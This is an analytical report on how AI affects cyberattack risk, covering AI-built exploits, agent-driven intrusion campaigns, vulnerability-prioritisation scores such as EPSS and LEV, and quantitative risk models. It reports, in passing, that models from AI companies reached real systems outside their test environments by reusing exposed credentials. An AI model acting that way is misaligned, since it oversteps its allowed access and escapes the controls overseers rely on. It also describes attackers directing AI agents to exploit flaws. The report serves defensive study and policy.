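VulnCheck's catalogue would therefore miss many of these attacks, because a badly configured server or a leaked password is not a flaw in a product and has no CVE entry. An attacker can use thousands of them without changing the exploitation rate. This could explain why observers saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November, even though the NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September.

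Accidents during the AI companies' own tests fit the same pattern. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These models were probably much better at building exploits than the models most criminals use, but an easier way in was often available.

### Confirmed attacks with AI-built exploits

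There is still little public evidence of attackers using exploits that AI built. The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 is the first known case. CrowdStrike has since described another, an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and told an AI agent to find a way in, without suggesting where to look or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through a website's input.

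The Argentine case shows that an attacker no longer needs to understand a flaw to exploit it. But SQL injection is an old, well-understood type of mistake, and exploiting it usually takes far less skill than breaking into a modern browser. If the flaw was in software the organization wrote for itself, it may never get a CVE entry.

CrowdStrike's Eric Loui described the case at a conference in November. He said that the company tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and that even older models with weak safeguards work well enough for many of these groups. CrowdStrike sells protection against them.

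There are probably other cases, because an exploit rarely shows who or what wrote it. Loui could repeat the attacker's instructions, which suggests that CrowdStrike had seen the attacker's logs. The FBI's alert draws on analysis of ARTEX control panels that attackers were running. Researchers had found more than 1,600 such panels open to the internet by early November. Some attackers left the word "artex" in the labels their software sent to victims' servers.

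Investigators therefore learn most about careless attackers whose tools are easy to detect. A skilled group that built an exploit with AI, tested it privately and used it on a few chosen victims would leave little sign that it had used AI. The reports are good evidence that many AI-assisted attacks use simple methods, but weak evidence that few use sophisticated ones.

Google attributes the rise in exploitation up to August to quickly built exploits, which is a reason for caution here. The NCSC describes a later period and a different set of attacks, so both trends could be happening at once.

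### Whether the summer's figures still hold

The finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws still holds for the first half of 2026. Nothing reported in the autumn shows that attackers have since exploited a much larger share. They have exploited two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs, which is also a small share. Publishing large numbers of AI-found flaws does not seem to have caused a matching increase in attacks on them, although most have been public for less than a year.

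The broader conclusion that some people drew from the result has not lasted. CyberScoop's July headline read "the threat level has not changed", and Garrity called AI's impact "real but modest". By November the number of attacks had risen, for reasons that nobody could have seen in a count of exploited CVEs. Garrity was more careful than the headline, and warned that exploitation is often discovered late and that the situation could change as stronger models became widely available.

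The autumn evidence is mostly about N, the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, N × P × h. Cheap agents let a small group attack many organizations at once. There is much less evidence about h, the harm from each success. None of these reports describes a loss anywhere near $800 million. The closest to a single broad event was on 16 November, when hackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a service for managing websites, to insert malicious code into sites belonging to at least 178 organizations. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports the attack without linking it to AI, and adds that officials had not connected that month's outages to ARTEX or to any cyberattack.

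The autumn attacks are also weak evidence of what attackers would do with stronger models. ARTEX can run on many models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which do not refuse requests presented as security testing. Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available during a period that began only in November.

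## Choosing which flaws matter

An organization that cannot install every fix has to guess which flaws attackers will use. Researchers can score a method of guessing by recording which flaws it flags and later checking which ones attackers exploited.

### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the method flagged. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited. Flagging every flaw gives 100% coverage but an efficiency equal to only the overall exploitation rate.

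The most common method is to fix flaws that score high on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates from 0 to 10 how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm would follow. Jacobs and Roytman, in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, tested several CVSS cut-offs on 6,550 flaws, of which attackers exploited 276 (4.2%) within a year of the flaws' publication. They compared the results with those of their own prediction model.

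| Method | Flaws flagged | Exploited among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 9 or more | 813 | 69 | 25% | 8.5% |
| Severity 7 or more | 2,773 | 173 | 63% | 6.2% |
| Severity 4 or more | 6,241 | 267 | 97% | 4.3% |
| Prediction model, set to 63% coverage | 1,091 | 173 | 63% | 16% |

An organization that fixed every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have fixed 2,773 flaws and still missed 103 that attackers exploited. Picking flaws at random would have been 4.2% efficient, so the severity score did only about 1.5 times as well as chance. The Cyentia Institute found a similar result in its larger 2024 dataset, where this rule covered 63% of exploited flaws at 10% efficiency.

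Severity scores predict exploitation poorly because they leave out whether anyone wants to attack the product. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) points out that a flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software can be less dangerous in practice than one scored 6.5 that ransomware groups are using.

### How EPSS works

Jacobs and Roytman's model was the first version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST now publishes free of charge. Every day, EPSS gives each CVE a probability that sensors will detect exploitation in the next 30 days. The first version predicted exploitation within 12 months and was simple enough for a spreadsheet. It added up points for 16 traits of a flaw and converted the total, L, into a probability:

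P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−L</sup>)

BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that many people expected to produce a worm, shows how the model worked. Like every flaw, it started at −6.18. It gained 2.44 points for being in a Microsoft product, 2.00 for having an exploit in an attack toolkit and 1.50 for having a published proof of concept. Ten references to other documents added 2.42, and allowing an attacker to run code remotely added 0.80. The total of 2.98 gives a probability of 95%. Without the 3.5 points for exploit code, the probability would have been 37%. Attackers began using BlueKeep on a large scale about three months after Jacobs and Roytman presented the model.

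Later versions of EPSS use a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. Version 3 had about 1,500 inputs, and version 4 added online discussion of flaws and detections of malware on users' machines. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, explain that the model learns from records of past attacks but does not use a flaw's own attack history to score it. The developers found that including this history made the model worse at predicting new exploitation. A flaw already under attack can therefore have a low score. According to the EPSS documentation, evidence of exploitation should override the score.

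The current version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from May, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The score seems to be average efficiency across all levels of coverage, since random guessing would then score the share of flaws exploited in the period. The announcement doesn't give coverage or efficiency at particular cut-offs. Empirical Security, which is Jacobs's company, builds EPSS, sells support for it, and ran this test itself.

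### Old attacks and new ones

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more meant fixing 50.7% of all flaws. This covered 74.6% of the flaws exploited in the next 30 days, but only 6% of the flaws fixed were exploited in that period. EPSS v4 reached about the same coverage by flagging 6% of all flaws, of which 47% were exploited.

That test is easier than judging a new flaw, as defenders must. It covers about 12,000 flaws that attackers exploit every month, and in the Cyentia data, most flaws exploited in any given month had been exploited before. A model can therefore do well by recognizing the old flaws that attackers keep trying.

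In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder test at the University of Milan. They took the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, left out flaws already on CISA's list of exploited flaws, and flagged the top 5% by each method. They then checked which flaws CISA added to its list over the next 180 days.

| Test | Method | Share flagged | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
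| Empirical Security, flaws of any age | Severity 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| | EPSS v4 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from March to December 2025 | Severity | 5% | 5 of 40 | 0.26% |
| | EPSS v4 | 5% | 16 of 40 | 0.83% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from January to March 2026 | Severity | 5% | 4 of 11 | 0.53% |
| | EPSS v4 | 5% | 3 of 11 | 0.40% |

In 2025, EPSS did about eight times as well as random choice, but fewer than one in a hundred of the flaws it flagged were added to CISA's list. That share is so low partly because the list is short. More than half of the flaws that CISA later added were in neither method's top 5%.

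The severity results depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties. So many flaws scored 9.8 that publication dates decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the 2025 selection. With other tie-breaks, selecting by severity would have included between 3 and 9 of the 40 exploited flaws, still fewer than selecting by EPSS did. For early 2026 the range is 1 to 5 of 11, so either method could have included more.

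EPSS scores can also change quickly. One flaw in the study was published in December 2025 and scored 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month. CISA added it to its list seven weeks later. An organization that checks scores only when a flaw is published would miss such changes.

### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

Peter Mell, then at the US standards institute NIST, and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) in May 2025. LEV uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. If p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> are its scores at the start of each 30-day period since publication, then

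LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

A small chance of exploitation each month can add up to a large one over time. A flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy never had an EPSS score above 16%, but after 20 monthly periods its LEV, the estimated probability that it had ever been exploited, was 70%.

Mell and Spring wanted to estimate how many flaws attackers have exploited, measure how complete the lists of exploited flaws are, find flaws missing from those lists, and correct EPSS scores that are too low because attackers have already exploited the flaw. They do not intend LEV to replace the lists. Even with a cut-off of 10%, LEV found no more than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list, because many exploited flaws had very low scores.

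The metric's margin of error is unknown and seems to be large for older flaws. Applied to all CVEs in January 2025, the formula gives 39,925 exploited flaws, or 14.6%. The sensors that supply EPSS with data had recorded exploitation of only 13,807 by May 2024. Mell and Spring describe LEV as a lower bound on observed exploitation, but here it is almost three times the observed number. They warn that earlier versions of EPSS were less accurate, and errors in those old scores probably explain much of the difference. For flaws published since March 2023, which have only version 3 scores, the estimate is a more plausible 1.5%.

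### How AI helps each side choose

Attackers choose which flaws to exploit and which victims to target. The autumn reports on ARTEX suggest that AI already helps them find the weakest point in an organization they have picked. There is less evidence that it helps them choose among published flaws.

Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) gives some idea of what attackers look for. Of the flaws newly exploited in the second quarter of 2026, 62% needed no action by a user, compared with 53% a year earlier. Only about 40 flaws were newly exploited in each quarter, so the difference is about four flaws.

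AI could also make choosing less important by making it cheap to try every flaw. An attempt by GPT-5.5 in the ExploitGym test cost about $35. At that price, one attempt at each of the 10,740 flaws disclosed in August 2026 would cost about $376,000, while trying only the most promising 5% would cost under $19,000. The true cost would be higher, because ExploitGym supplied the vulnerable software and an input that triggered the flaw. Choosing well would still save a small criminal group a lot of money, but a state agency could afford to try them all.

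Software makers have to separate real flaws from false reports and decide which to fix first. In June, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview produced fewer false positives than earlier models and ranked flaws by severity more accurately. Epoch AI partly credited the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit can confirm that a reported flaw is real. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a report is false, because Mythos Preview fully exploited only 8 of the 21 real Windows flaws in Anthropic's test.

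Epoch AI's evidence came mostly from companies using the model. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks said it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and that this helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Cloudflare and curl's developers also reported few false positives. However, curl's later rejections and Claude's inflated severity ratings weaken both of Epoch AI's conclusions.

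Defenders choose which fixes to install first. Mell and Spring cite research that companies fix about 16% of their open flaws each month, while attackers exploit only about 5% of all flaws. Companies could therefore fix most of the dangerous flaws promptly if they could identify them. EPSS, a form of AI, is the best evidence that AI can help with this.

The evidence on language models is less encouraging. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes SSVC, a framework that replaces a single score with a decision based on questions about a flaw's exploitation and impact and the affected system's exposure and importance. *FORGE* (2026) cites a study in which language models answering these questions consistently overestimated the danger and often disagreed with experts. Overestimates are a problem because a method that marks too many flaws as urgent does not save defenders any work.

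Existing methods also often disagree. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that Koscinski and colleagues ranked 600 Microsoft flaws using four scoring systems, and only five flaws appeared in all four lists of the top 100. If the rankings had been random and independent, the expected number would have been about 0.5.

No method that scores CVEs can help with a forgotten key or a badly configured server, which attackers often used in the autumn.

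### Strain on the system in 2026

In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every new entry in its National Vulnerability Database. It had added details such as severity scores and affected products to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. It now gives priority to exploited flaws on CISA's list and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order defines as critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organization has provided one.

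Defenders therefore depend more on scores from the submitting organizations, some of which rate flaws in their own products. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's study, sources other than NIST already supplied 76% of the severity scores for the 2025 flaws and 65% of those for early 2026. Without those scores, the severity method would have found one of the 40 exploited flaws from 2025 instead of five, and none of the 11 from early 2026 instead of four.

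The growth in disclosures also makes severity cut-offs less useful. Rapid7 counted 8,539 new flaws with severity scores of 7 or more in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed near 40. A team that fixes everything in that range has twice the work for about the same number of exploited flaws.

CISA (2026) responded in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix flaws. The deadline depends on whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives them full control. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions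 and must check whether attackers have already broken in. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a report for the Taiwanese news site iThome, adds that the three-day deadline also applies to an exploited flaw on an exposed system if it meets either of the last two conditions. Agencies can disconnect the system instead of fixing it.

CISA had usually allowed two to three weeks to address exploited flaws. The new deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026. On the same day, matching rules become mandatory under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA has already set some very short deadlines. One was two days away when DiMolfetta (2026) reported it on Tuesday 27 October in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

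At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell in the three-day class, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon figures quoted by CISA officials support his doubt. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

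The directive relies on observed attacks instead of predictions. However, the three-day deadline applies only after CISA has learned of an attack and listed the flaw, which is too late for the first victims.

### Prediction when exploits are cheap

EPSS was trained on data from a time when exploits were hard to build, so its predictions may fail if AI makes building them easy. In the 2019 model, published exploit code was one of the strongest predictors of exploitation. If a flaw had both a toolkit exploit and a proof of concept, its odds of exploitation were multiplied by about 33. If attackers can build their own exploits in an afternoon, the lack of public code no longer means that a flaw is safe. Anthropic's results on Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited raise the same concern about forecasts by human experts.

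AI could also make EPSS overrate harmless flaws. *FORGE* points out that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code as a major input without checking that the code works, so large numbers of fake AI-written exploits could raise these flaws' scores. Version 5 of EPSS filters exploit code better, which may help. *FORGE* proposes having AI agents test exploits and using the results to correct the scores.

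Other parts of the model should hold up better. Attackers will still prefer widely used products, whatever an exploit costs. The developers can also retrain the model on new attacks, though 15 months passed between versions 4 and 5, long enough for attackers to change their habits. Accuracy fell only slightly during version 3's two years of use, but those years ended in March 2025, before AI models could reliably write difficult exploits.

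There is no clear sign of failure so far. Google found that attackers were quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws up to August, which suggests that they still chose many of the flaws defenders would expect. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's study, EPSS's coverage fell from 40% for flaws published in 2025 to 27% for flaws from early 2026. But the later group included only 11 exploited flaws, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

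A convincing sign would be a lasting fall in coverage when researchers use the same version of EPSS, flag the same share of flaws and compare flaws of the same age. Another would be attackers exploiting much more than 1% of the flaws that EPSS scores at 1%. A rise in the number of exploited low-scoring flaws would not be enough, because the total number of low-scoring flaws is growing too. It would also help to know whether attackers were exploiting more flaws that had no public exploit code, or more memory flaws in well-protected software, since easier exploit development should affect those most.

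Researchers would need about 200 exploited flaws from each period to confirm a fall in coverage from 40% to 27%. At the 2025 rate, CISA's list would take about four years to supply that many for one period, so VulnCheck's longer list would be a better source. Detecting a fall to 10% would take only about 30 exploited flaws from each period.

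## Risk models built from expert estimates

Records of past attacks cannot show how much damage attackers will do with AI that did not exist at the time, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made one of the first detailed attempts to do this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Several of them work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, and they hope regulators will one day set limits based on models like theirs.

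They estimate the expected worldwide loss per year from one type of attack as

actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

This is the formula N × P × h again, with the number of attempts N written as the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker. Murray and colleagues applied it to nine scenarios. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how AI at the level of late 2025 changes the expected loss.

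| Attacker | Attack | Way in | Loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud | Phishing | Up |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Purchased passwords | Up |
| One to three criminals | Selling access to networks | Phishing | Up |
| Ten professionals | Flooding a service with traffic | None needed | Up |
| Ten professionals | Ransomware, smaller companies | Exploited flaw | Up |
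| Ten professionals | Ransomware, large companies | Exploited flaw | Down |
| State-level team | Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Zero-day | Up |
| State-level team | Sabotage of a large power utility | Zero-day | Up |
| Top state unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Left open | Down |

### A baseline without AI

Murray and colleagues publish the full calculation for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The attackers are ten-person gangs that rent ransomware from a larger criminal group. They break in through an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing program, steal files and then lock them.

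To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues assume that about 700 affiliates work with the main ransomware groups and that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They estimate that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and lock files, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The 29% comes from a survey by the security company Sophos and is the only data on exploited flaws used directly in the baseline.

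Three rough calculations gave different estimates of how many attacks a gang attempts each year: 150 based on the working time an attack needs, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a gang needs to stay motivated. The final estimate was 200.

An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and include getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. Multiplying the nine uncertain steps gives

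0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

These probabilities are mostly judgement. Murray and colleagues could find no data on how often exploits work, so they chose 60% as the probability of getting in, with a range of 25% to 90%.

The damage per success, about $0.8 million, comes mainly from Sophos's survey of recovery costs. It includes $165,000 for ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The expected loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

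Past records already show a weak point in the baseline, which implies about 13 successes per gang per year. LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as a whole gang when they count attackers, but as one person when they calculate attempts from past successes. LockBit's record suggests about three successes per gang per year if an affiliate is a whole gang, or about 35 if an affiliate is one person.

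### From test scores to losses

To add AI to the formula, Murray and colleagues had to link test scores to the formula's factors. They used Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real flaws that companies paid researchers to report. They asked experts to estimate the new value of each factor if an AI could solve a particular task and all easier ones. The approach follows a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

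Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence, then revised these estimates after discussing the results with the others. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each person, so the panel covered only ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They also had the simulated experts estimate the panel's scenario for comparison, and one human specialist checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

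A computer then fitted a probability curve to each expert's range for each factor. It drew a random value from each of one expert's curves and multiplied the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produced a distribution of possible losses that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

Placing a real AI on this scale required another approximation. BountyBench has no official order of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had language models rank its tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI tool they knew of had found the flaws in five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added these ranks to get 113 and treated the tool as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105, although it had solved only two of those 14.

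The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware against smaller companies. The last three rows are products of these values, as in the baseline.

| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
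| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |

The loss grows about two and a half times with the AI of late 2025 and nearly six times with an AI that solves every task. Each factor at most roughly doubles, but these small increases multiply together. Today's best models are probably closer to the last column, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

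In the full simulation, the 90% range for the annual total with the AI of late 2025 is $9 million to $1.7 billion. The most likely total is $103 million. The $1 million gap between that and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure how much AI adds, because in a distribution this skewed, the most likely total is far below the product of the most likely factors.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts, and of the damage, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the panel's estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

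### Which factors AI changed

AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in invoice fraud, where the simulated experts thought AI could already write convincing personal emails. Expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. The fall is also partly an artefact, because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

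Murray and colleagues measured each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its increase, so that the contributions of multiplied factors add up. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In their summary, they list execution (running code), impact (such as locking data) and initial access (getting in) as the attack steps with the most uplift. Their detailed results also include lateral movement and privilege escalation. The uplift at each step varied a lot between scenarios, and in some of them AI lowered the chance of getting in.

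The human panel's discussion explains some of the disagreement. Experts who expected many more attacks argued that finding flaws and writing exploits takes gangs the most time, and that AI could do much of that work. Others replied that the hardest part of joining a ransomware group is not technical, citing the one-bitcoin deposit that LockBit demanded from new affiliates. They also doubted that gangs would want more police attention. Better AI may also do little to raise ransoms, because gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford.

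### No separate place for finding or weaponizing flaws

None of the nine scenarios separates finding a flaw from turning it into an exploit. The ransomware calculation sets the chance of obtaining exploit code at 100%, with or without AI. That is reasonable for gangs that use published exploits, but AI help with turning flaws into exploits can then appear only indirectly, as more gangs, more attempts or a higher chance of getting in. The two sabotage scenarios start with an attacker who already has a secret flaw.

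The choice of test score adds to the problem. BountyBench scores finding, exploiting and fixing flaws separately. Murray and colleagues used the score for finding flaws to estimate how often gangs get in through flaws that are already public, where turning a flaw into a working attack matters more than finding it. A score for finding flaws would miss differences like one in Anthropic's tests, where models that found crashes equally often differed fourfold in how often they took control of programs.

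### Average losses and catastrophes

The models estimate average yearly losses, which can hide the risk of a catastrophe. The ransomware baseline has 2,000 attempts a year, each with a 6.4% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, about 128 succeed in a typical year, and total losses are rarely far from $102 million. If every attempt in a year instead relied on the same exploit, with a 6.4% chance of working everywhere and otherwise failing everywhere, the average loss would be the same, but about one year in 16 would bring 2,000 successful attacks and a loss of $1.6 billion.

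Real attacks fall between these extremes. WannaCry and MOVEit were closer to the second, since one exploit worked against many victims at once. None of the nine scenarios describes a self-spreading attack like WannaCry. Sabotaging a large utility could cause a catastrophic loss, but by cutting off about a million customers rather than by breaking into thousands of companies.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has rare extreme values, which they should model separately. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they offer as a starting point for criticism. They think comparisons between scenarios are more useful, but these also require caution because eight of the nine scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI.

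### Where severe attacks cost the most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes a slow or expensive part of an attack quick or cheap. To find those parts, they took thirteen severe attacks since 2010, including WannaCry, NotPetya and the Equifax breach, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how many working days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI.

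| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it took at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Acting on the goal, such as stealing data | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Controlling the intrusion from outside | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 of 13 |

These shares limit how much AI can save at one stage. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with the average cost split would still cost 64% as much as before, so a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making reconnaissance free as well would raise that to 2.2 times. For a larger increase, AI would have to help across several stages or enable attackers who previously could not complete a stage at any price.

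The 36% is an imprecise measure of exploit-building because the stages come from the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model that has no separate stage for finding flaws and whose weaponization stage also includes writing malware. The costs also assume that the attacker does all the work. The group behind WannaCry, which relied on a leaked exploit, spent much less than a Google expert starting from scratch would.

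Even so, this survey is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the ransomware baseline, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks that caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm. It also agrees with the WannaCry records, in which building the exploit was the step that held the attackers back.

### Organizations that nobody bothered to attack

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the main danger is to "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor login. Murphy and Stone think most trailing-edge organizations escape serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets.

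AI could remove that protection by making each attack cheaper. Suppose an attack on a company has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000, for an expected gain of $2,000. If the attack requires $5,000 of skilled labour, it isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent can do it for $500, the company becomes a worthwhile target even though its defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone add that AI would let less skilled people attack and make culprits harder to identify.

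The paper uses Equifax to show why defenders may not keep up. The company started installing a critical fix within days of its release in March 2017 but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and went unnoticed for 76 days. An earlier audit had told Equifax to improve its software inventory and automate patching, but the company had not done so in time.

One objection is that attackers already avoid many targets so as not to provoke governments, and would continue to. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to coordinate when there are more attackers, and that attackers often misjudge the damage they will cause. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause wide disruption.

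The autumn 2026 attacks, in which attackers used cheap AI agents against neglected systems, fit their forecast well. This is some evidence against the simulated experts' prediction that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts per attacker. The evidence is not decisive, because the FBI and NCSC accounts do not show whether each attacker made more attempts or more people became attackers.

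Murphy and Stone do not estimate how many more organizations would suffer attacks or what the attacks would cost. More break-ins at small companies would raise total losses but add much less to the risk of catastrophe, unless many of those companies shared a vulnerable product or supplier.

### Thresholds based on capability

AI developers can avoid many of these estimates by basing their rules on what a model can do. OpenAI used test results to place Astra at its Critical level, without having to guess how many criminals would use it or what an average attack would cost.

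Murray and colleagues object that such rules do not measure risk, so a company cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. The definition of the threshold also matters. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw that already had a fix, but a model that could only turn published fixes into exploits would not meet the zero-day test for OpenAI's Critical level. It might still qualify by carrying out new kinds of attack.

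Google DeepMind's threshold is based on expected additional harm, which is closer to what matters, but it raises the same questions that Murray and colleagues had to answer with expert judgement.

### What past records could test

Historical records could replace or check many of the baseline figures. They are much less useful for estimating the effect of AI.

| Input | Main basis in the ransomware model | Records that could test it | What they would miss |
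|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Counts of groups, assumed shares | Seized servers, lists of victims | People whom AI would bring in |
| Attempts | Working time, judgement | Honeypots, attackers' own logs | Who made each attempt |
| Getting in | Judgement | Patching data, incident reports | Many failed attempts |
| Later steps | Judgement, surveys of defences | Investigations of break-ins | Intrusions nobody noticed |
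| Damage | Victim surveys | Insurance claims, company accounts | Losses larger than any so far |
| Effect of AI | Human and simulated experts | Attack rates before and after new models | Models nobody has used yet |

Murray and colleagues checked their baseline against recorded ransom payments. The baseline gives each gang about $2.1 million a year in ransom. Extending that income to an assumed 3,000 people in the trade gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in payments that the analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. However, this tests only the product of attempts, success rate and ransom. If the true number of attempts were twice as high and the success rate half as high, the result would be the same. The check also covers only about a fifth of the damage per attack, because the rest is recovery costs.

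The estimates for AI can be tested against future data. For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' values imply about 2.2 times as many attempts once AI solves every benchmark task (18 × 250 compared with 10 × 200). Researchers could compare that increase with the number of such attacks in 2026 and 2027. Japan's count of breach reports is too broad for this test.

Existing records can't show how often a model at OpenAI's Critical level would lead to severe harm, because no cyberattack has yet caused harm on that scale. Experts can only estimate this from smaller attacks and tests.

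## Comparing the three kinds of AI help in one calculation

Murray and colleagues' scenarios have no separate factors for discovery, weaponization and triage, but a simpler calculation can include all three. The expected loss in a year from disclosed flaws is

L = D × w × u × S × ℓ

D is the number of flaws disclosed, w is the share that attackers turn into working exploits, and u is the share of those exploits that they use. S is the number of systems per flaw that are still unpatched when the attack starts, and ℓ is the average loss per unpatched system, counting those that nobody attacks as zero. If there are 50,000 flaws, attackers turn 4% into working exploits and use a quarter of those, and each flaw has 2,000 unpatched systems with an average loss of $1,000, then attackers exploit 500 flaws and cause $1 billion in losses. The number of flaws and the resulting exploitation rate of 1%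 are realistic, but the other inputs are illustrative.

AI help with discovery raises D. Help with weaponization raises w, and also raises S if it makes weaponization faster. AI that helps attackers choose better raises u, S and ℓ, while AI that helps defenders choose better lowers S.

### Room to grow and limits

Doubling any of the five factors doubles L, so we cannot rank them from the formula alone. The ranking depends on how far each factor can rise and on what else limits attackers.

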